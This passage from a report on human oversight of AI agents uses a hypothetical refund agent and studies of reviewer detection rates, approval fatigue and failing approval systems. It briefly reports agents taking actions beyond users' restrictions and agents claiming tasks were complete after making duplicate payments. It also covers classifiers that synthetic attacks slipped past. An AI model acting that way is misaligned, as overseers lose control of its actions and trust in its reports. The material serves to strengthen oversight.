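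Escalating only the exceptions lets people spend their time on doubtful cases. Tang and colleagues describe an invoice workflow in which a model extracts the supplier and the amount, and ordinary software then fixes the format, checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. If the match is ambiguous, the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. But if the model misreads €1,900 as €1,300 and nothing in the database contradicts it, the invoice may go through without human review.

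Sampling afterwards provides the estimate of *p* that a company needs to use the formula. It also gives staff a chance to find recurring errors.

The table assigns each step of the refund agent's work to one of these methods, with a €250 threshold. The threshold is based on a 60% detection rate, so the retailer should revise it after testing its reviewers.

| Step | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
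| 1. Read the message and identify the order | Escalate exceptions | A message that could fit two orders needs a person, because choosing the wrong one spoils every later step |
| 2. Look up the records | Sample afterwards | Reading records changes nothing, and software can flag missing ones |
| 3. Find the relevant policy | Sample afterwards | A mistake here is likely to recur, so a sample has a good chance of finding it |
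| 4. Plan the remaining work | Approve the plan if it covers many customers | One mistake would affect every payment, whereas a single refund rarely justifies the time |
| 5. Decide whether to pay | Escalate exceptions | Refusals of €250 or more, new products and unclear photographs need judgement |
| 6. Send the payment | Approve each payment of €250 or more | The money is hard to recover, and fixed rules can check smaller payments |
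| 7. Confirm that the payment went through | Escalate exceptions | If the payment system doesn't reply, trying again could pay the customer twice |
| 8. Write to the customer and record the outcome | Sample afterwards | Software can check the address and amount, and a clumsy sentence does little harm |

Suppose a person reviews all 100 large requests at step 5 or step 6, along with 30 doubtful small ones, and staff also sample 50 finished cases. Those 180 reviews a day would take 12 hours and cost €540. Reviewing everything would cost €3,000.

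### How often people are involved now

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from the public API that other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude labelled each call from its context. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

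Those figures almost certainly don't hold for the refund agent. At the study's rate, requiring approval for irreversible actions would interrupt an agent less than once in 100 tool calls. But nearly half the sample was software engineering, where an agent can edit and test a file many times before anything leaves the computer. The study's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the refund agent does for every request.

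The study is also limited because it covers one provider's models and Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic checked some labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, Anthropic's customers may review work later in ways that the data doesn't show. Some of the calls were probably tests rather than real work. Being "involved in some way" is also a much looser standard than approving an action.

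Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring them harder tasks.

The evidence on experience comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

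That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the interruptions prevented harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs. Some of the rise in automatic approval could come from people changing a default setting that required manual approval.

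Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions are a useful addition to escalation rules, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

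Tang and colleagues found a very different figure for n8n, a platform where people build automated workflows by connecting apps and models in a diagram. They analysed 6,003 public workflow templates that use language models, tracing the paths from each model to actions such as sending an email or updating a database, and recording what came between them.

| What stands between the model and an outside action | Share of workflows |
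|---|---|
| A person | 2.78% |
| Software logic, such as a condition or format check | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 26.52% |
| The model has no detected path to an outside action | 22.71% |
| The analysis could not trace the model | 6.20% |

Even among workflows with a path to an outside action, only 3.9% (167) had a person on such a path. The researchers counted a workflow if any one of its paths had a human gate, so some of the 167 also contain paths without one. But their software searched for explicit signs of approval and could have missed informal ones. Public templates are also often tutorials or demonstrations, and a company might add an approval step before using one.

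The 73% and 2.78% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's study could count a user who asks a coding agent for a change and reads the answer as human involvement, whereas the n8n figure requires an approval step before the action. The n8n study is more relevant to a company choosing where to require approval, although it describes how workflows are designed, not what happens when they run.

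Large companies report more caution, at least in what they plan. In April and May, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion for its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026). To manage the risks of agents, 52% favoured having a person validate outputs without overseeing each action or decision. That share was 25% in the second quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third (KPMG, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that in KPMG's first-quarter survey for 2026, 43% said they had identified high-risk uses in which they would not let agents act autonomously.

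Many companies seem less clear about when a person should overrule the system. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, a third of leaders said overrides happened case by case without formal criteria, and only 29% said that exceeding a preset risk threshold triggered an override. Technology companies were somewhat more systematic. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), 23% reported case-by-case overrides and 40% reported overrides triggered by a risk threshold.

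### Should preset limits replace action-by-action approval?

Security specialists have debated throughout 2026 whether people should supervise every agent action. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that several speakers opposed this at the RSAC security conference in March. Google Cloud's chief operating officer said that human involvement in many defensive processes is "just too slow" against an attack by agents. This argument is strong when a breach can take 30 seconds, but it is weaker for refunds because a customer can usually wait an hour for a €600 refund.

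The alternative is to decide in advance what an agent may do. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing these limits down as a "behavioral envelope" that separate software enforces while the agent runs. The limits then hold even if the agent doesn't follow them. Their design also includes checkpoints where work pauses for a person, so preset limits can be used without removing people.

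Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. It judges each action in context, checking for ones that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

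Anthropic's case rests partly on the experiment in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The second comparison is less convincing because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in both results because it sells the product.

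For coding, there is fairly strong evidence against having a person approve every action. Anthropic argues that rules requiring such approval would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

Approvals are most worth keeping where a harmful action looks normal. A command that deletes a database often looks dangerous, but a €600 refund for the wrong order looks the same as a correct one, so a classifier that sees only the payment request can't catch the error. Automated checks also miss some harmful actions. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

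The review formula helps show why automated checks can still be worth using. If a check costs one cent and catches only 10% of errors, using it on a €30 refund saves six cents, so it pays for itself. But if it also blocks 1% of correct refunds, at €5 per block, those wrongful stops add almost five cents, which is much more than the cost of running the check and uses up nearly all the gain. A company comparing a person with an automated check therefore needs to measure *f* as well as *d*.

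The two camps largely agree that people should oversee high-risk actions, and most of their disagreement is about ordinary ones. After the Black Hat security conference in August, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) called for change in its title, while IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reported that security leaders wanted human oversight for high-risk actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. For ordinary actions, the retailer has little reason to make a person approve each one. It should let fixed rules and automated checks handle small refunds and have people review large ones, as long as the reviewers catch enough errors to justify their cost.

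People who are expected to intervene also need a way to stop the agent quickly. In a preview of a 2026 ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. In an hour, the refund agent would handle another 125 requests, worth almost €10,900.

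## How well people catch agents' errors

The case for reviewing the retailer's large refunds depended on an invented detection rate of 60%. In four experiments published in 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of an agent's harmful or faulty actions. The 14% figure comes from the largest experiment.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

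Human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as they answered more prompts. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

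The 13.6% figure may not apply to other companies' reviewers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing by approving a bad command, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than engineers do at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the experiment, which a company would need to know to compare the two fairly. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest.

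However, the test was easier than much real reviewing because the command was obviously dangerous, unlike a €600 refund for the wrong order.

### What approval rates can't show

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions. The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

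The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how many errors people catch either, since users also turn down sound plans. The rate also varies between products. In a deployment of HULA, another coding system, engineers approved 82% of plans.

Interviews with 10 software practitioners suggest that many people review agents' plans quickly. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that six of the 10 described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later. The practitioners also tended to check whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its plan would work. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". To measure how often people catch faults in plans, researchers would have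 to insert known faults and count how many of them reviewers notice.

### Experiments with more frequent errors

People did better in the other three experiments, where errors were much more common.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%), although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

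In 79% of the failed tasks, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

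Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions. They stopped 45% of the bad actions with an ordinary approval prompt and 76% with a screen that stated what the action would do.

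Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They may have allowed some of the others deliberately. Thirty approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many users would probably welcome, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was away.

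| Experiment | How common bad items were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two tasks in six, with two more that failed visibly | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Six actions in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Seven actions in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences stated | Six actions in 12 | 76% |

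People probably look harder when they keep finding errors, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. The retailer's agent is wrong in one case in 50, so its reviewers' situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers than to that of Yan's participants. The retailer shouldn't assume that its reviewers will reach 60% because people in a study did.

### Do reviewers get used to approving?

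The best long-run evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on open-source projects. The group wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews in which people requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of people became more approving, but 28% became less so.

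This could be habituation, where people inspect less because they have approved so many similar changes. But the agents may also have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during the period, and approving more of their code would be sensible if it contained fewer mistakes.

Yu and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. Approvals rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done, and the calendar date added almost nothing. If better code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. The typical pull request also didn't get smaller, so later ones were no easier in that respect. But people may have learned which jobs an agent does well and given it more of those, which would also make approvals rise with experience.

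In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose. This is good evidence that reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, but it would also be expected if the agents were improving.

Yu and colleagues give the most weight to the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers with good reasons to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely, so the fall suggests habituation. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't settle whether habituation explains the fall, as the researchers acknowledge.

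Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the planted command was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared. The fall from 17% to 5% is therefore stronger evidence that repetition itself makes people less careful, at least within one session. Habituation probably also explains part of the rise in code approvals, but nobody knows how much.

A visible failure can make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks contained an error that the checks exposed. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The second group is tiny, but the pattern is worrying for refund reviewers, who may see 50 correct decisions between errors.

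### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

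Studies with language models have found the same tendency, even in doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were unchanged for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

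The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can make the problem worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then let them revise their answers after seeing a model's answer with citations. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor abandoned the right answer.

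Nearly all of those reversals happened when the doctor thought a citation supported the model. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they did. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive, so doctors who already believed the answer may have judged its sources more kindly. Still, the refund agent can create the same situation when it cites genuine records to support a refund for the wrong order.

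Wrong advice did less damage in the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists reviewed samples with and without help from an AI model. They lost accuracy by adopting a wrong answer from the model in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), partly because the model was wrong in only 120. Even when the model was wrong, it caused this harm only 10% of the time, which is still much better than the dermatologists' result. An accurate system causes little harm through automation bias even if its users rarely question it, so improving the refund agent would also limit the damage from inattentive reviewers.

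### Why reviewing fewer cases might stop more errors

If people become less reliable as they review more, each unnecessary review makes the later ones worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this effect. No people took part in it. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a minimum of 0.2. For the *n*th review, it is:

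*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25. At the 45th review, which is 20 beyond capacity, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th review and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, labelling 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, mostly using a language model for the unclear ones. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. Turan then varied the threshold to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

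| Capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose a queue of 100 doubtful refunds contains ten errors, spread evenly, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the reviewer checks all 100, average reliability is about 56%, so 4.4 errors get through. Suppose instead that software picks out 40 of the refunds, including nine of the ten errors. Average reliability over 40 reviews is 94%, so the reviewer misses about half an error. The software also left one out, so about 1.5 errors get through in total.

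This works only if the software finds enough of the errors, which in this example means at least six of the ten. If the 40 refunds included only five, about 5.3 errors would get through, more than if people reviewed everything.

The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it is not evidence that they do. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that people tire, and chose the capacity and rate of decline without fitting them to data from real reviewers. The simulated reviewer is also far too good at catching errors when fresh, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A company should use the model for the general idea and measure the numbers itself.

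### Remedies that researchers have tested

Reducing the number of prompts should help, according to the model, and Yan's experiment tested two ways of doing this. In one group, a language model approved eight harmless actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% for people who answered all 18 prompts. Removing harmless prompts therefore saved effort but didn't make people more vigilant. Fewer prompts could still help in a longer session, since a day of 18 prompts may be too short to tire anyone.

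Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Some of this group were recruited later instead of being randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that people may relax once they have set some rules.

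There is stronger evidence for giving reviewers better information. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 people using each. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with an ordinary prompt to 32.5% when people also saw the exact action, the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps. They fell further, to 24.2%, when the screen organised the same facts around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This further drop is uncertain, because the results are also consistent with the reorganisation having no effect.

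The extra information also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the consequence screen, and raised the share of legitimate actions people rejected from 8% to 14%. At the retailer, those extra rejections would mean more delayed refunds and annoyed customers.

A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The format of an explanation also matters. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an experiment with 101 radiologists, step-by-step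 reasoning improved accuracy most, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

Warnings about particular cases look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the ratings.

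The retailer could copy this by having a second model rate each proposed refund and flag the doubtful ones for the reviewer. Reviewers might then ignore every refund that isn't flagged. If both models misread the same photograph, the rating would make the error harder to catch.

The evidence for plan review is weaker than its popularity suggests. Felder and colleagues compared their own planning tool, Waypoint, with the standard plan modes in Claude Code and Codex. The 16 developers who tried both took longer with Waypoint, but felt more in control and made more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it. Their feeling of control doesn't show that they caught more errors. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, to compare people who could edit an agent's plan with people who had to accept it. From their review of earlier work, Felder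 and colleagues warn that checking a plausible plan before it runs can increase misplaced trust.

The evidence also only partly supports asking people to judge a case before they see the agent's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received AI help as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this doesn't establish that judging first catches more AI errors. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also committed to an answer first, yet when the model contradicted a correct answer, they abandoned it more than a third of the time. An initial answer does at least create a record of where the reviewer and the agent disagree, and the retailer could send those refunds to a second person.

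### Remedies that people have only proposed

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests. They also suggest checking long runs of approvals a second time, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on later defects. They tested none of these measures. Rotation takes few resources, but it could do harm if it replaced skilled reviewers with less skilled ones, since the advanced programmers did much better in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

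The evidence for workload limits is slightly better, because the detection rate in Anthropic's experiment fell as prompts accumulated. But the only direct test of a limit is Turan's simulation. A proper trial would randomly assign people to shorter or longer review shifts and compare how many errors each group stopped.

A third proposal is to let the agent finish its work and have the user review all the changes at the end. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned off prompts or approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. The researchers built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. On 112 routine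 tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions, but this doesn't show that people will spot a bad change in the final batch. Discarding the changes also can't undo everything an agent has done, such as reading a password.

### What this means for the refund agent

Reviewing the retailer's 100 large requests takes one person 6.7 hours a day, compared with about 67 hours for all 1,000. The smaller job barely fits into one shift, and the reviewer would spend almost the whole day looking for two errors.

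Over a five-day week, those 100 daily requests contain about ten wrong decisions. A reviewer who detects 60% of errors would stop six of them. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the reviewer would stop one or two a week, and at 5%, about one every two weeks. If the detection rate falls from 17% to 5%, the refund at which a review breaks even under the review formula rises from about €880 to €3,000, well above the retailer's typical large refund.

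Dividing the work would therefore be sensible. Under Turan's assumptions, one person with a capacity of 25 who reviewed all 100 requests would have an average reliability of about 56%, while four people who reviewed 25 each would stay within their capacity. The total time would still be 6.7 hours and the cost €300, as long as each of the four had other useful work for the rest of the day.

The real capacity could be higher or lower than 25, because a four-minute refund review is different from approving a command in a few seconds. The retailer can measure it by planting known errors at different points in the shift to see when the detection rate drops, then have each person stop reviewing before that point.

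## Making an approval control what the agent does

A reviewer's decision on a refund is useful only if it controls the payment, so that a wrong refund is stopped and a correct one reaches the customer. Clicking "Approve" or "Reject" doesn't guarantee this. According to *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), most systems keep approvals outside the workflow that acts on them, as a click in an interface or an entry in a log. The program that makes the payment may never check them.

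### One €600 refund from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a €600 coffee machine arrived cracked. The customer bought another of the same model in March, so the agent could easily pick the wrong order. The amount is above the retailer's €250 threshold, so a person has to approve the payment.

1. The agent proposes a payment with every argument filled in: the order number, the item, €600 and the card that paid for the order. "Refund this customer" would be too vague, because the agent could still choose the order after the approval.
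2. The software around the agent saves a fixed copy of the evidence, including the customer's message, the photograph, the delivery record and the policy clause. If someone edits the policy tomorrow, the copy still shows what the reviewer relied on.
3. The reviewer sees what the payment will do, next to the records themselves.
4. The reviewer decides, and the software stores the decision with the reviewer's name, the exact payment, the evidence and an expiry time.
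5. Just before paying, the software checks that the payment is still the one the reviewer approved and that the conditions for it still hold.
6. The payment system pays once, even if the software has to send the request again.
7. The software reads the payment record and stores the result beside the decision.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with different faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers 17 security flaws, since fixed, in which an agent product did something that its approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval. One product, for example, displayed a command but hid some of its arguments. Storing the exact action and comparing it with what is about to run would catch these 12. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as someone rewriting an approved script, but the approval still applied, so the software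 needed to check again.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this a stale approval. Suppose a team has spent nine of its ten budget credits, and a request to spend one more is waiting for a person's approval. If another agent spends the last credit in the meantime, approving the request takes the team over its limit. The same thing happens at the retailer if a shop assistant refunds the coffee machine by hand while the agent's request is in the queue. Peng and Wu propose rechecking the facts when the person decides, or reserving the money while they are deciding. The retailer could similarly mark the order "refund pending" so that the shop's till can't refund it too.

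Step 6 is harder than it looks, because a payment request can time out after the payment has gone through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the leading models repeated it 0.5% of the time, because they checked before trying again. They repeated the action 56% of the time when the original request was still on its way and the check found nothing.

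The remedy is an idempotency key, a label the software sends with each request. A service that receives the same key twice acts once and returns the original result. Offering keys for every action cut the duplicate rate in Li's experiments from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

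*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from the request's inputs and, by default, treats a match within 24 hours as a repeat. This could block a legitimate second refund of the same amount on the same order. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving the key from the approval record, since each approval has its own.

### What the reviewer's screen must contain

Approval prompts often show a command and leave the reviewer to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a long line of shell code that included an error message and a search, but the code's only effect on the user's files was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one of them. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing command. Short commands can be just as hard to judge,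 since approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains.

The equivalent for a refund would be a prompt showing only a function name, an order number and "600". A better prompt would read: "Pay €600 to the card ending 4417 for the coffee machine delivered on 2 November. This customer has another order for the same model, from March."

The consequence screen that did best in Hossain and colleagues' experiment quoted the user's original restriction word for word and took the exact action from the system's log, not from the agent's description. It also stated the combined effect in one place, linked each claim to the records behind it, and marked any gaps. For a refund, the restriction would be the current policy clause, and the records would include the evidence saved in step 2 and any other orders that might fit.

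The quality of a summary like this depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test without reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for six. The screen also didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps; people approved seven of 30, the same number as with an ordinary log. Nobody in the study saw a deliberately wrong summary, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers would notice one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, also recommends previewing an action's effects, but it leaves the claim that previews improve decisions as a hypothesis to test.

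### The November 2026 audit

A careful decision made on a good screen can still fail to reach the payment system. The audit in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tests approval systems against two obligations. A rejected action must never happen, and one that is later reversed still counts as a violation. An approved action must finish within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold. Testing both matters because an agent could meet the first obligation by doing nothing, or the second by carrying out every action.

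Deng and colleagues found that three models almost always followed approval decisions. They tested each model on 100 retail cases, running every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models completed 293 of the 300 approvals and carried out no rejected action. But with only 100 rejections per model, the true rate at which a model carries out rejected actions could still be as high as 3.7%.

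The seven unfinished cases had different causes. In one, the model cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, though the person had already approved it. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the one on the order. In at least one, stopping was reasonable because the model had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it.

The worst losses came from frameworks, the ready-made software that companies use to build and run agents. CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. The fault appeared in workflows with branches that run side by side and later join. If one branch finishes while another waits for a person, the framework has to keep a record that the join is half complete. CrewAI saved the approval and the finished branch's results but lost that record, so it never scheduled the approved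 action. When the researchers restored the record, all 672 actions ran. CrewAI had stopped every rejected action, so a company that tested only rejections would have missed the fault.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. When a person approved two order cancellations and both approvals came back in one reply, the framework carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with every model, but never when the approvals came back separately. A retailer whose agent had this fault could approve two refunds together and pay only one customer.

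In a third framework, Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. While the agent was paused, another authorised payment reduced the balance. Agno then resumed and made the transfer anyway in all four test cases with each model. It had kept the approval, but nothing checked the reserve again before the money moved.

Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows built on n8n. Of the 59 where they could compare approval with rejection, four went ahead after "Reject". Three waited for an answer but didn't check what it was before sending a customer a response, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth took its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained an approval step, so counting approval steps, as Tang and colleagues did for n8n, doesn't show how many work.

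These figures show that the same fault can recur every time a workflow has a particular structure, so it is worth testing for before launch. They don't estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose risky cases and the CrewAI runs repeated 37 distinct actions for 20 customers under different conditions.

### Recording the approval inside the transaction

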